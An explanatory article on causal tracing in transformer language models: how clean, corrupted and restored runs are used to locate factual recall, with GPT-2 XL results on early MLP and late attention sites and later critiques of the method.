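# Causal tracing and the location of factual recall in transformer MLP layers

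## How a transformer completes a factual sentence

Causal tracing is a method for finding which internal states of a language model matter when it completes a factual sentence. A researcher gives the model a prompt such as "The Space Needle is in downtown", damages the model's representation of the subject so that the answer "Seattle" becomes unlikely, and then restores single undamaged states to see which of them bring the answer back. Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022) introduced the method in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT* and applied it mainly to GPT-2 XL, which OpenAI released in 2019. Based on their results, they proposed that the model recalls facts in its feed-forward layers, usually called MLP (multilayer perceptron) layers, at the last piece of the subject's name.

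That proposal combines claims of different strength. An internal state can carry enough information to produce "Seattle" even if the adjacent module didn't compute it, and a module can compute that information even if the fact is stored in another module's weights. Much of the later argument over causal tracing is about which of these claims a given experiment supports. Following that argument requires a fairly exact picture of how a transformer predicts the next word from a prompt.

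### From text to a probability

The transformer is the standard architecture for large language models (Jurafsky and Martin, *Speech and Language Processing*, 2025). GPT-style transformers are autoregressive, meaning they take a stretch of text and return a probability for every possible next token, usually a word or part of a word. To write longer text, the program picks a token, appends it and runs the model again.

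A transformer processes a sentence as a sequence of tokens, which are words or fragments of words. GPT-2, which Radford, Wu and colleagues presented in *Language Models are Unsupervised Multitask Learners*, has a vocabulary of 50,257 tokens. They built it by byte-pair encoding, which starts from single bytes and merges sequences that often occur together, so common words tend to end up whole and rarer ones in pieces. A diagram by Meng and colleagues splits "The Space Needle is in downtown" into seven tokens: The, Space, Need, le, is, in, downtown. Most of the later results concern the position of "le", the last subject token, because it is the first point in the sentence at which the whole name has appeared.

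The model turns each token into a vector, a list of numbers, and adds a second vector that encodes the token's position. In GPT-2 XL, these vectors have 1,600 entries and pass through 48 layers, each of which revises every vector. The vector for token $i$ after layer $l$ is called a hidden state and written $h_i^{(l)}$, with $h_i^{(0)}$ for the starting vector.

After the last layer, the model uses the hidden state of the final token, here "downtown", to compute a raw score, or logit, for each of the 50,257 tokens. The softmax function converts these scores into probabilities that add up to one. If the model completes the sentence correctly, "Seattle" has the highest probability. The final states of the other six tokens do not affect this prediction. Anything the model has computed about the Space Needle at an earlier position affects the answer only if it reaches the last position by the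 final layer.

### What each layer adds

A layer changes a hidden state by adding two vectors to it:

$$h_i^{(l)} = h_i^{(l-1)} + a_i^{(l)} + m_i^{(l)}$$

Here $a_i^{(l)}$ is the output of the layer's attention module at token $i$, and $m_i^{(l)}$ is the output of its MLP. Because layers only add to the hidden state, it is the sum of the starting vector and everything the attention and MLP modules have contributed at that position so far. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, call this sum the residual stream and point out that information stays in it unless a later layer removes it. This makes it hard to locate a computation, because if the state at "le" after layer 20 matters, the useful part of it may have come from layer 20, from layer 5, or a little at a time from each layer in between.

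Attention is the part of the layer that moves information between tokens. It works through several attention heads, and each head computes, apart from some rescaling, a weighted sum over the tokens $j$ up to and including $i$:

$$\sum_{j \le i} w_{ij}\, M\, h_j^{(l-1)}$$

The course notes *Formulation* (Loftus, Ripa and Troitskii, 2024) break the operation into steps. For token $i$, the head compares the vector of each of these tokens $j$ with that of token $i$ and uses the comparison to compute a weight $w_{ij}$ between 0 and 1. It also passes each vector through a learned linear map $M$. The output is the sum of the mapped vectors, each multiplied by its weight. Every layer has several heads working in parallel (25 in GPT-2 XL), each with its own maps, and their outputs add up to $a_i^{(l)}$. A head at "downtown" that gives a large weight to "le" therefore copies some of the information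 at "le" to the position where the model makes its prediction.

The MLP has no access to other tokens. It takes the vector at one position and transforms it:

$$u = h_i^{(l-1)} + a_i^{(l)}, \qquad n = \sigma(W_{fc}\,\gamma(u)), \qquad m_i^{(l)} = W_{proj}\,n$$

The module adds the attention output to the incoming state, which gives $u$. It rescales $u$ (the function $\gamma$), multiplies the result by a first weight matrix $W_{fc}$ that expands it to four times its length, and applies a nonlinear function $\sigma$ to each entry, which gives the intermediate vector $n$. A second matrix $W_{proj}$ brings $n$ back to the original length. In GPT-2 XL the intermediate vector has 6,400 entries, and researchers call each entry a neuron. The same two matrices serve every token in the prompt. (Attention acts first here and the MLP works on its result. Some later models, such as GPT-J, run the two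 in parallel.)

This division of labour gives some reason to suspect that the MLPs store the fact. The prompt does not contain the word "Seattle", so the link between the tower and the city has to come from the model's weights, and most of those are in the MLPs. Each MLP's two matrices hold about 20 million weights, which comes to 983 million over 48 layers, out of roughly 1.5 billion parameters in the model. But attention modules have weight matrices too, and a head that copies a vector also transforms it, so the architecture alone does not rule out attention supplying part of the fact.

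### The grid of tokens and layers

Meng and colleagues lay the computation out as a grid. Each token has a row, with "The" at the top and "downtown" at the bottom, and each layer has a column, with the first layer at the left and the last at the right. For the example prompt in GPT-2 XL, the grid has seven rows and 48 columns, which makes 336 hidden states. An attention output and an MLP output contribute to each one. The starting vectors form an extra column at the left edge, and the model's prediction comes from the bottom right corner. Every causal tracing result is about some place on this grid. The two regions discussed most in the literature are the early site, in the row of the last subject token, and the late site, in the bottom row.

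The equations above number the layers from 1, with 0 for the starting vectors. Meng and colleagues number the layers from 0 to 47 when they report results by layer, so layer 1 here is their layer 0.

Information moves through the grid in only two ways. It moves right along a row, since each state includes the previous one, and attention carries it down to lower rows. It never moves up, because the causal mask limits attention at a given token to that token and the ones before it. The mask makes next-token training possible, since a model with access to later tokens would copy the word it had to predict.

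Because of the mask, the state at "le" depends only on "The Space Needle". At every layer, it is the same vector whether the sentence continues with "is in downtown" or "opened in the year". So if the model recalls something about the Space Needle at "le", it does so before any word has indicated which property is needed. It would have to recall several properties at once, or at least something from which later steps can pick out the right one. The information that the sentence needs a city becomes available only in the lower rows, and it has to be combined with what was recalled somewhere on the way to the bottom right corner. Only attention can bring the two together, since the MLPs cannot move information between rows.

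A state can be important to a prediction without storing the fact. The model computes its prediction from the corner state alone, so copying an undamaged version of that state into a damaged run completely restores the original answer, for any fact and any prompt. This does not mean that the model stores all its facts at the end of the last row. Restoring the answer with a state further up and to the left is much more informative, because the architecture does not guarantee that result, but the same caution applies to a lesser degree.

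### Facts as triples

To study recall across many facts, researchers write each fact as a triple $(s, r, o)$ of subject, relation and object, for example (Space Needle, is located in, Seattle). A prompt gives the subject and relation and leaves the model to predict the object. Many prompts can express the same triple, and "The Space Needle is in downtown" is one prompt for this example. *Knowledge Neurons in Pretrained Transformers* (Dai, Dong and colleagues, 2021) follows the usual convention that a model knows a fact if it can predict the correct object. This tests the model's behaviour but doesn't show how it arrives at the answer.

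Most causal tracing experiments use facts from CounterFact, a dataset of 21,919 records. Meng and colleagues built it from ParaRel, an earlier collection of paraphrased prompts, and the public database Wikidata to test whether one can overwrite a fact in a model without changing facts about similar subjects. Each record contains a true triple, a prompt for it, a false object that fits the same relation (such as Paris for the location of the Space Needle), rephrased prompts, and prompts about similar subjects.

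### The question before 2022

The idea that MLP layers store knowledge predates causal tracing. In *Transformer Feed-Forward Layers Are Key-Value Memories*, Geva, Schuster and colleagues (2020) argued that an MLP works like a lookup table with soft matching. Each neuron has a key, which is its row of weights in the first matrix, and a value, which is its vector of weights in the second. The better the incoming state matches the key, the more of the value the layer adds to its output. They tested this on a 16-layer model trained on Wikipedia text. For each of 160 randomly chosen keys, they collected the 25 training passages that activated it most strongly. Graduate students looked for patterns in these passages and found at least one for every key. In the lower layers the patterns were mostly superficial, such as passages ending in the same word, while the upper layers had more keys that responded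 to a topic, such as television shows.

A key that responds to television shows is not the same as a stored fact about one of them. The evidence on the values was also weaker. Geva and colleagues checked how often a value's most favoured token matched the token that followed the passage that activated its key most strongly. The rate was close to zero in the first ten layers and rose to 3.5% above them, far above chance (0.0004%), but the great majority of values still had no match. Meng and colleagues list this work among studies of masked models, which fill in blanks and can use the words on both sides, but the model read from left to right, as GPT does. The study mainly lacked an experiment on facts. The key-value description is still in use, for example in *Transformer Key-Value Memories Are Nearly as Interpretable as Sparse Autoencoders* (2025).

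Dai and colleagues studied factual recall in a 12-layer version of BERT, a masked language model. For a query like "The capital of Ireland is" followed by a blank, they scored each MLP neuron by raising its activation in steps from zero to its normal value and summing how strongly the probability of the correct answer responded at each step. They kept the neurons that scored highly across different wordings of the same fact, about four per fact, and found most of them in the topmost layers. Setting these "knowledge neurons" to zero lowered the probability of the correct answer by 29% on average, compared with 1.5% for neurons chosen because they were highly active. This is good evidence that the neurons contribute to the answer, but weaker evidence that they store the fact, because about 70% of the probability remained without them. A more important limitation is that Dai and colleagues examined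 only the neurons at the blank, where the model produces its answer, so they did not test what BERT was doing at the word "Ireland".

The tool for a wider search came from a study of gender bias, mainly in GPT-2 models. *Causal Mediation Analysis for Interpreting Neural NLP* (Vig, Gehrmann and colleagues, 2020) used a method that measures how much of a cause's effect passes through an intermediate step. In the paper's illustration, a drug gives patients headaches, and the aspirin they take for them has an effect of its own. In a language model, the cause is a change to the prompt and the intermediate step is a neuron or an attention head. Given "The nurse said that", the model in their worked example assigned "she" a probability of 22.4% and "he" 3.1%, and replacing "nurse" with "man" reversed the order. Vig and colleagues then kept the original prompt and set only chosen components to the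 values they would have had under the altered one. In the smallest standard GPT-2, changing 10 of the 144 attention heads in this way had as much effect on a test of pronoun resolution as changing all of them.

By 2021, researchers had a theory that MLP layers store knowledge, some evidence for it at the answer position of a masked language model, and a method for measuring what individual components contribute. The MLPs of GPT-style models were still largely unexplored. Elhage and colleagues had worked out in detail how attention moves information in very small transformers, but they left MLP layers out of most of their analysis and reported much less success in understanding them. Nobody had yet examined a GPT-style model token by token and layer by layer to see where it recalls a fact.

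## How a causal trace is computed

Meng and colleagues adapted the method of Vig and colleagues to test factual recall. They compare a clean run, a corrupted run and a restored run of the same prompt. The runs use the same weights and differ only in the vectors that pass through the model. In each run, they measure the probability that the model assigns to the correct answer.

A language model can process the same prompt any number of times, so a difference between two runs must come from whatever the experimenter changed. Researchers cannot repeat a case this way in most causal research. Vig and colleagues point out that in a drug trial, nobody can observe the same patient both with and without the treatment.

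### The three runs

In the clean run, the model receives the unaltered prompt, and the program stores every hidden state and the output of every attention module and MLP. Arora's (2023) notebook *Causal Tracing (ROME)* reproduces the paper's first example with GPT-2 XL. (ROME is the editing method that Meng and colleagues published together with causal tracing.) For the prompt "The Space Needle is in downtown", the clean run gives "Seattle" a probability of 97.6%. The next most likely token, a piece of "Bellevue", gets 0.3%.

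In the corrupted run, the program adds random noise to the starting vectors of the subject tokens, here The, Space, Need and le:

$$h_{i*}^{(0)} = h_i^{(0)} + \epsilon_i, \qquad \epsilon_i \sim \mathcal{N}\big(0, (3\sigma)^2 I\big)$$

The asterisk marks values from the corrupted run. Each entry of $\epsilon_i$ is drawn independently from a normal distribution with mean zero and standard deviation $3\sigma$, where $\sigma$ is the standard deviation of the model's token embeddings (the vectors that represent the tokens before the first layer). In Arora's notebook, $3\sigma$ is 0.135. The noise vector has 1,600 entries and about three times the magnitude of a typical embedding, so it largely obscures the original. Weaker noise doesn't work well because it leaves little to restore. When Meng and colleagues used a standard deviation of $\sigma$, the answer's probability hardly fell on average.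 *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models* (Zhang and Nanda, 2023) recommends swapping in another real subject instead of adding noise, a choice that affects the results.

The model then computes all its layers as usual. The noise enters at only four positions, but attention spreads its effect to "is", "in" and "downtown", changing the states there too. With Arora's single draw of noise, the probability of "Seattle" falls to 2.6%. The most likely tokens are now "Los" (3.3%) and "San" (3.2%), which begin the names of several American cities. Toronto, Chicago and Houston come after "Seattle". The model can no longer identify the tower, but it still predicts a city because no noise was added to the words "is in downtown".

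Heimersheim and Nanda (2024) stress in *How to use and interpret activation patching* that methods that copy activations from one run into another detect only the components that handle the difference between the two runs. In causal tracing, which is one of these methods, the runs differ in the subject of the prompt. A trace may therefore miss the parts of the model that work out that a city should come next, because they do this in both runs.

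The third run, the restored run, starts from the same noisy vectors as the corrupted run. The program overwrites the model's state at one token and layer with the state it stored in the clean run, and the model computes everything after that point normally. Arora's code fixes the random seed, so both runs have the same noise and differ only in the overwritten state.

When the program restores the clean hidden state at "le" after layer 15, attention heads in layers 16 to 48 can read it from the later positions. The states at "The", "Space" and "Need" are still noisy, and those at "is", "in" and "downtown" come from 15 layers of corrupted computation. If "Seattle" nevertheless becomes likely again, the restored state carried enough information to recover that prediction.

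### Total and indirect effects

Let $P[o]$ be the probability of the correct object $o$ in the clean run, $P_*[o]$ its probability in the corrupted run, and $P_{*,\,\text{clean } h_i^{(l)}}[o]$ its probability when the program restores the state at token $i$ and layer $l$. Meng and colleagues define two quantities:

$$\text{TE} = P[o] - P_*[o]$$

$$\text{IE}\big(h_i^{(l)}\big) = P_{*,\,\text{clean } h_i^{(l)}}[o] - P_*[o]$$

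The total effect (TE) is how much the noise lowers the probability of the correct answer. The indirect effect (IE) is how much of that drop is reversed by restoring one state. Both terms come from causal mediation analysis. Causal tracing treats the noisy prompt as the original input and removing the noise as the intervention. Mediation analysis also defines a direct effect, which here is the effect of removing the noise while holding the chosen state at its corrupted value. Meng and colleagues computed the direct effect but found it noisy and uninformative.

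Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023), in *Does Localization Inform Editing?*, give figures for a similar prompt, "The Space Needle is in the city of", in GPT-J, an open model with 6 billion parameters and 28 layers. The probability of "Seattle" is 0.923 in the clean run and 0.001 in the corrupted run. Suppose that restoring some state raises it to 0.600 (this third number is invented for illustration). Then

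$$\text{TE} = 0.923 - 0.001 = 0.922, \qquad \text{IE} = 0.600 - 0.001 = 0.599$$

Many studies divide the second number by the first:

$$\text{normalised IE} = \frac{P_{*,\,\text{clean } h_i^{(l)}}[o] - P_*[o]}{P[o] - P_*[o]} = \frac{0.599}{0.922} \approx 0.65$$

Restoring the state recovers 65% of the probability that the answer lost when noise was added. A value of 0 means that restoring the state changed nothing, and 1 means that it returned the answer to its clean probability. The value can also be negative, because restoring a state sometimes makes the answer even less likely.

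Normalising matters because the amount of probability to recover varies greatly between facts. A gain of 0.10 would be only 11% of the gap for the Space Needle in GPT-J. In Meng and colleagues' sample for GPT-2 XL, the probability of the correct answer averages 27.0% in the clean run and 8.47% in the corrupted run, so the same gain would be more than half of the average gap.

### The loop over tokens, layers and prompts

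To trace one prompt, the program repeats the restored run for every cell of the grid. For the example prompt, it does 336 runs each for the hidden states, the MLP outputs and the attention outputs, or 1,008 in all. According to a comment in Arora's code, this takes about a minute on an ordinary graphics card. Researchers usually present the results as a heat map, in which darker cells mark larger effects. Hase and colleagues reduce each heat map to a single curve by taking the largest effect over all tokens at each layer.

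The values in the cells do not add up to the total effect, because neighbouring states in a row contain much of the same information, so restoring either one recovers much of the same probability. A long dark stretch in a heat map may therefore reflect a single contribution that stays in the residual stream for many layers.

A single draw of noise may happen to do unusually little or unusually much damage, and a single fact may be unusual too. Meng and colleagues therefore averaged over both, with $K = 10$ noise samples for each of $N = 1{,}000$ prompts:

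$$\text{ATE} = \frac{1}{NK}\sum_{n=1}^{N}\sum_{k=1}^{K}\text{TE}_{n,k}, \qquad \text{AIE}(i,l) = \frac{1}{NK}\sum_{n=1}^{N}\sum_{k=1}^{K}\text{IE}_{n,k}(i,l)$$

Because prompts differ in length, $i$ here refers to a token's role, such as the last subject token or the last token of the prompt, rather than its position. Averaging also lowers the peaks somewhat. If one fact has its strongest effect at layer 12 and another at layer 20, the average at each of those layers is lower than the effect for the fact that peaks there.

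The 1,000 prompts cover only facts that GPT-2 XL gets right, so an average indirect effect describes only such facts. Meng and colleagues let the model continue prompts from CounterFact, always taking the most likely next token, and kept the texts in which it named the correct object before any other capitalised word. They cut each text off just before the object and used the rest as the prompt. This selection is necessary because if the model can't produce a fact, there is no correct prediction to damage or restore.

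There are two ways to average normalised effects, and they can give different results. Park and Jo (2026), in *Knowledge Editing for Masked Diffusion Language Models*, compute the ratio for each fact and then take the mean, which puts models with very different baseline probabilities on one scale. But the ratio becomes unstable when the noise lowers the probability only slightly. If a fact has a clean probability of 0.12 and a corrupted one of 0.10, a gain of 0.02 counts as full recovery, just as a gain of 0.922 does for the Space Needle. For this reason, Park and Jo excluded facts with a clean probability below 0.1 from one comparison between models. The other method divides the average indirect effect by the average total effect. This avoids the instability but gives more weight to facts with the largest gaps between clean and corrupted probabilities.

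### Hidden states, module outputs and windows

Restoring a hidden state is a much bigger intervention than restoring the output of one module. Because a hidden state is a running sum, putting back the clean version at token $i$ after layer $l$ changes the corrupted run by

$$h_i^{(l)} - h_{i*}^{(l)} = -\epsilon_i + \sum_{k=1}^{l}\Big[\big(a_i^{(k)} - a_{i*}^{(k)}\big) + \big(m_i^{(k)} - m_{i*}^{(k)}\big)\Big]$$

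Restoring the hidden state at position $i$ and layer $l$ removes the noise at that position and repairs every attention and MLP contribution up to that layer. Restoring only the MLP output of layer $l$ adds a single term, $m_i^{(l)} - m_{i*}^{(l)}$, to the residual stream. The noise and the corrupted outputs of all the other modules remain. A large effect for a hidden state shows that the useful information has arrived at that position by that layer. Finding out which kind of module delivered it requires separate traces of the MLP and attention outputs.

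When Meng and colleagues restored the output of one MLP or one attention module at a time in GPT-2 XL, the effects were generally negligible. They concluded that the decisive information builds up over many layers. The formula above makes this plausible, since at layer 18 one MLP output is only one of 36 contributions. The next MLP at "le" also receives a vector that is still mostly corrupted, so it adds another corrupted output.

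Another reason is the way logits convert into probabilities. Heimersheim and Nanda note that adding 2 to a logit can raise a probability by one percentage point or by 40, depending on the starting probability. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that "Seattle" has a probability of 0.1% and that each of ten MLPs adds 1 to its logit when restored. If all other logits stay the same, restoring one MLP raises the probability to 0.3%, a change too small to see on a heat map, but restoring all ten raises it to 96%.

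Meng and colleagues therefore restored the outputs of ten adjacent MLPs at once, all at the same token, and did the same for attention. The value they plot at layer $l$ comes from restoring layers $l-4$ to $l+5$. Hidden states don't need a window because each one already includes the outputs of the layers below it. Other studies use different window widths. For example, Hase and colleagues restore five layers by default.

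Windows make the effects visible but reduce the resolution. Ten layers are about a fifth of GPT-2 XL and more than a third of GPT-J, so a peak at layer 17 means only that restoring the whole stretch around layer 17 works well. Windows also distort the results near the first and last layers, where part of the window would fall outside the model. According to Hase and colleagues, with ten-layer windows, the value plotted at layer 1 comes from restoring just layers 1 to 5, while the value at layer 5 comes from restoring layers 1 to 10. This gives layer 5 an advantage over the layers below it that is unrelated to what it computes. When they used narrower windows, the peaks for many facts moved toward the first and last layers.

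One also cannot divide a window's effect among its layers. In *Multi-component Causal Tracing in Large Language Models*, Yan, Wei and colleagues (2026) intervened on pairs of MLP layers in the smallest GPT-2, using a test of gender bias, and found that the joint effect often differed from the sum of the two separate effects. Zhang and Nanda found that windows usually produce higher peaks than the summed effects of single layers. They advise reading each value as the joint effect of the full window and trying single layers first.

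### What a large effect implies

If restoring a state at "le" brings back most of the probability of "Seattle", that state is sufficient to raise the answer's probability in a damaged run. This depends on everything the noise left alone, including the words "is in downtown" and the weights of all later layers. Within those limits, the result is causal because changing the state changed the prediction. This is stronger evidence than a correlation between the state and the answer.

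Restoring a state can bring the answer back even if the model doesn't need that state. Heimersheim and Nanda explain why with two small circuits, in which a component C depends on components A and B. In an OR circuit, C works if either A or B does. Restoring A alone in a corrupted run brings the answer back, but damaging A alone in a clean run does no harm, because B still works. In an AND circuit, C works only if both A and B do. Damaging A alone in a clean run destroys the answer, but restoring A alone in a corrupted run has no effect, because B is still corrupted. Causal tracing only restores states, so it can also show no effect for a state the model needs.

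To test whether a component is necessary, researchers must disrupt it in a clean run. Hase and colleagues set MLP outputs at the subject tokens to zero, five layers at a time, and recorded what share of the original probability was lost. Park and Jo zeroed windows of ten MLPs at the last subject token. These tests can understate a component's importance because other components sometimes compensate for the loss. Heimersheim and Nanda cite work in which this compensation made up for about 70% of a missing contribution.

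A large effect also does not show where the model computed the answer. Another toy circuit from Heimersheim and Nanda completes "Nobel Peace" with "Prize". An attention head in the first layer copies information about "Nobel" to the position of "Peace", and a neuron in the second layer responds to the combination by raising the logit of "Prize". Restoring the neuron's output is enough to recover "Prize", but restoring the head's output is not, because the vector for "Peace" is still corrupted. A trace would therefore identify the neuron but not the head, even though the neuron depends on the head in the clean run. In general, a restored activation comes from the clean run, so it already includes the results of earlier layers' computations.

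For the Space Needle, a large effect at "le" after layer 15 could have two explanations, which the trace can't distinguish. Earlier layers may already have linked the tower to Seattle, in which case the restored vector contains the answer or something close to it. Or the vector may contain little more than the information that these tokens name the Space Needle, and layer 16 or later may make the link to Seattle. This is possible because the later layers work normally in the restored run.

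Restoring MLP outputs narrows the possibilities somewhat. If restoring a window of MLP outputs recovers the answer and restoring a window of attention outputs at the same token does not, the MLPs contribute something that matters to the answer. But their clean outputs depend on clean inputs, so they may be passing on, in a different form, what attention or lower layers supplied. To address this, Meng and colleagues ran a further experiment, called severing, that restored a state while holding the MLP outputs at their corrupted values.

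A causal trace can't show whether the weights of those MLPs store the fact, because all three runs use the same weights and differ only in their activations. If the weights of layer 5 stored the link between the Space Needle and Seattle, and the MLP at layer 17 merely amplified the result, restoring the output of layer 17 could still bring the answer back. Meng and colleagues therefore treated storage as a separate hypothesis and tested it by rewriting weights. Hase and colleagues concluded from their own editing experiments that causal tracing reveals where a model's representations carry factual information, and that the best place to change a fact is a separate question.

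## What tracing found in GPT-2 XL

Meng and colleagues traced 1,000 prompts that GPT-2 XL completed correctly, using ten noise samples for each. The noise lowers the average probability of the answer from 27.0% to 8.47%. This average total effect of 18.6 percentage points is the probability that a restoration can recover.

The selection rule required only that the correct answer be the most likely next token. With 50,257 possible tokens, an answer can rank first with far less than half of the probability, so a probability of 27.0% is compatible with the model having learned these facts. With noise added, the probability is still 8.47%, nearly a third of the original, probably because some relations have only a few common answers and the model can make a decent guess from the uncorrupted part of the prompt.

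To average over prompts of different lengths, Meng and colleagues sorted the tokens into six groups: the first, middle and last tokens of the subject, the first token after it, any further tokens, and the last token of the prompt. In "The Space Needle is in downtown", the middle tokens are "Space" and "Need", the first token after the subject is "is", and "in" is the only further token. The averaged grid has six rows and 48 columns, with large effects in two regions, the early site and the late site.

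### The early site

The early site is at the last subject token. Restoring a single hidden state there at layer 15 raised the probability of the answer by 8.7 percentage points on average, or 47% of the total effect. (Meng and colleagues count layers from 0, so this is the sixteenth of 48.) That is a large effect for one vector in an otherwise corrupted run, especially since the causal mask prevents that vector from carrying information about the relation, which comes after the subject.

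The figure of 8.7 points comes from the paper's main text, but an appendix lists a restored probability of 15.0% for the same experiment, which would be a gain of only 6.5 points. The appendix also lists 15.0% for the MLP windows, which matches the main text.

The evidence that MLPs matter at the early site comes from restoring ten adjacent MLP outputs at the last subject token. The effect was largest, a gain of 6.6 points, when the window was centred on layer 17 and covered layers 13 to 22. Restoring ten attention outputs at the same token gained only 1.6 points.

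| What the program restores | Where | Average gain in the answer's probability | Share of the total effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| One hidden state | Last subject token, layer 15 | 8.7 points | 47% |
| Ten MLP outputs | Last subject token, around layer 17 | 6.6 points | 35% |
| Ten attention outputs | Last subject token | 1.6 points | 9% |
| Ten attention outputs | Last prompt token, around layer 32 | 8.0 points | 43% |
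| The final hidden state | Last prompt token, last layer | 18.6 points | 100% |

The best MLP window includes seven layers above layer 15, so the MLP gain is not simply part of the hidden-state gain. Restoring the window's ten MLP outputs also leaves the noise in the starting vector, yet it recovers about three quarters as much as restoring the complete hidden state. This is good evidence that what these MLPs add at this token matters to the answer.

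Attention at the last subject token may be necessary even though its figure is low. The token "le" occurs in many words, and the MLPs at its position have no direct access to "Space" or "Need", so if the vector there comes to represent the Space Needle, attention must have brought in the rest of the name. Restoring a window of attention may still have little effect, because it adds clean information about the earlier tokens to a vector that is otherwise noisy, and the MLPs that would have to process that information still receive a damaged input. In Heimersheim and Nanda's "Nobel Peace" circuit, restoring the attention head likewise has no effect, although the circuit needs that head.

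Sampling error probably doesn't explain the early site. Meng and colleagues calculated 95% confidence intervals for the average at each layer and found significant differences between the peaks and the other layers at both sites. *What does the Knowledge Neuron Thesis Have to do with Knowledge?* (Niu, Liu and colleagues, 2024) recalculated the averages with the same settings and found the same separation between MLPs and attention. *Do All Autoregressive Transformers Remember Facts the Same Way?* (Choe, Cho and colleagues, 2025) used 100 CounterFact prompts and also found raised effects in the early MLP layers of GPT-2 XL.

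The early site does not show up with every method, however. Meng and colleagues also mapped some of their example prompts with integrated gradients, the kind of score Dai and colleagues had used for neurons in BERT. The resulting maps were scattered and singled out neither the last subject token nor the middle MLPs. They concluded that integrated gradients responds to local features and misses the larger structure. The two methods measure different things, since integrated gradients sums many small sensitivities and causal tracing replaces a whole state at once. The disagreement therefore does not refute the traces, but it does mean that the case for the early site depends on interventions.

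### The late site

The late site is in the upper layers at the last token of the prompt, "downtown" in the example. Meng and colleagues call it unsurprising because restoring the final layer's state at that token always brings the answer back completely. Park and Jo also found a late site, in models of a quite different kind, and expected it for the same reason.

Attention has the largest effect of any module here. Restoring ten attention outputs around layer 32 (layers 28 to 37) raised the answer's probability to 16.5% on average, a gain of 8.0 percentage points. The best MLP window at the early site produced a smaller gain, so the traces show only that MLPs matter more than attention at one particular token.

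The importance of attention at the last token also follows from the architecture. The noise enters only at the subject tokens, so the starting vector of "downtown" is the same in the clean and the corrupted run. Each MLP takes input only from its own position, so any difference between the runs must reach "downtown" through attention. Restoring all 48 attention outputs there would therefore give every MLP its clean input, layer by layer, and reproduce the clean final state exactly. This would work for any fact, whether or not the model stores facts in its MLPs. The experiment adds evidence about location, because restoring only ten of the 48 attention layers, all in the upper half of the model, recovers 43% of the total effect.

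In GPT-2 XL, a single vector at the end of the subject's name carries much of what the prediction needs from the subject. This vector forms about a third of the way through the layers and before any word about the relation. Meng and colleagues presented this early site as a new discovery, and nothing in the architecture guarantees it. Attention heads at "downtown" could instead have read "Space", "Need" and "le" separately, and the MLPs there could have looked up the city. That would even have an advantage, because by then the model has processed the words that specify which property to retrieve. In such a model, restoring the vector at "le" alone would do little, since "downtown" would still receive damaged versions of the other pieces. The model could also have gathered the name at "is" or "in".

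Niu and colleagues concluded that the division between the two sites is less stable than the original paper proposed. When they reproduced the averages, they saw that MLPs also had a weaker but visible effect at the late site. They also pointed to an example trace that Meng and colleagues had published, for a fact about a person, in which restoring MLP outputs helps at both sites.

Late MLPs should have some effect. Once attention has carried information about the subject to the last token, the MLPs there receive different inputs in the clean and corrupted runs, so restoring their clean outputs can make the correct answer more likely. This is not evidence against the early site, but it complicates a simple account in which MLPs recall the fact at the subject and attention then copies it to the end, because MLPs at the last token may do some of the computation that produces "Seattle".

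Niu and colleagues also traced grammatical agreement, such as the choice between a singular and a plural noun after "those". Agreement between determiners and nouns did not show the contrast between early MLPs and late attention. For agreement between subjects and verbs, the two sites were less distinct, and the MLP effects peaked at layers 30 to 35, above the attention effects at about layer 25. Niu and colleagues argue that these results do not support Meng and colleagues' view that the early site reflects the recall of facts. That view would explain why the contrast is missing or weaker for grammar, but many traces of single facts also lack the contrast.

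### Prompts that do not fit the pattern

The most effective layer varies between prompts. When Meng and colleagues picked the best hidden state at the last subject token separately for each prompt, the answer's probability rose to 19.5% on average, a gain of 11.0 points. Restoring layer 15 for every prompt gained 8.7 points. The difference is much greater for MLP windows. Picking the best window for each prompt raised the answer's probability to 23.6%, close to its clean probability. This gained 15.1 points, compared with 6.6 for the window that is best on average. The best attention window for each prompt raised the probability to 19.4%.

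Choosing the highest of several hundred values inflates the result somewhat, because some of them are high by chance. This inflation probably doesn't account for the whole difference, since the gain from MLP windows more than doubles. Many facts therefore seem to have a run of MLPs that nearly restores the answer, but not always in the same place.

Meng and colleagues published several examples in which the decisive MLP outputs are not at the last subject token, but they do not report how common such cases are. Two of their traces use very similar sentences about Microsoft products. For NTFS, a file system whose name is a spelled-out acronym, the MLPs at the last letter are decisive for naming the developer, which is the usual pattern. For "Windows Media Player", the decisive MLP outputs are at "Windows", and the last words have little influence. Some of the information also seems to pass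 through attention at "Media".

"Mitsubishi Electric" behaves the same way. When the model recalls that the company is headquartered in Tokyo, restoring the state at "Mitsubishi" has a strong effect, while restoring the state at "Electric" makes the answer slightly less likely or leaves it about the same. In the detailed trace, the effect at "Electric" is negative. A plausible explanation is that a clean "Electric" after a garbled first word suggests other electrical companies, most of which are not in Tokyo.

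In these cases, the first word of the name is enough to predict the answer. "Windows" indicates Microsoft whatever follows, and "Mitsubishi" indicates Japan. "The Space", by contrast, could continue in many ways, so the subject is clear only at the end of the name. The last subject token may therefore matter because it is usually the point at which the model has enough of the name to identify the subject. If so, the early site would fall at an earlier token for names that can be identified sooner, and it appears at the last token in the averages because most names in the sample can be identified only at the end.

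In the remaining exceptions, the model may be guessing from general cues instead of recalling a fact. For the place where Madame de Montesson died, the decisive token is "Madame". Many people share this title, so it hardly identifies her, but it does suggest a Frenchwoman, and a model could guess a likely French place from that without knowing anything about her. In another example, the model has to name the instrument a musician plays, and the answer is the piano. Its confidence is low, and restoring any run of MLP outputs within the name fails to recover the answer. Meng and colleagues think the model guesses from the word "performing" in the prompt.

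The selection test depends only on the model's output, so the 1,000 prompts include some lucky guesses that the model did not strictly recall. These guesses probably weaken the average effect at the last subject token, so the effect at this early site could be stronger for facts the model really knows. But they could also strengthen the effect at other tokens, or at the last subject token when the end of a name hints at someone's nationality. Tracing can't distinguish a guess based on a French-sounding name from recall of a stored fact.

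### Severing the MLPs

The window results do not show whether the MLPs at the early site compute something new or only pass on what they receive. To test this, Meng and colleagues severed the MLPs, adding one intervention to the ordinary restored run.

The program first stores the outputs of all MLPs at the last subject token in the corrupted run. It then restores the hidden state at that token after some layer $l$, as before. From the next layer on, it replaces every MLP output at this token with the corrupted one. The state at a later layer $k$ becomes

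$$\tilde h_i^{(k)} = h_i^{(l)} + \sum_{j=l+1}^{k}\Big(\tilde a_i^{(j)} + m_{i*}^{(j)}\Big)$$

where $h_i^{(l)}$ is the restored clean state and $m_{i*}^{(j)}$ is the stored output from the corrupted run. The tilde marks values that the model computes afresh. In an ordinary restored run, the model would compute the MLP outputs afresh too.

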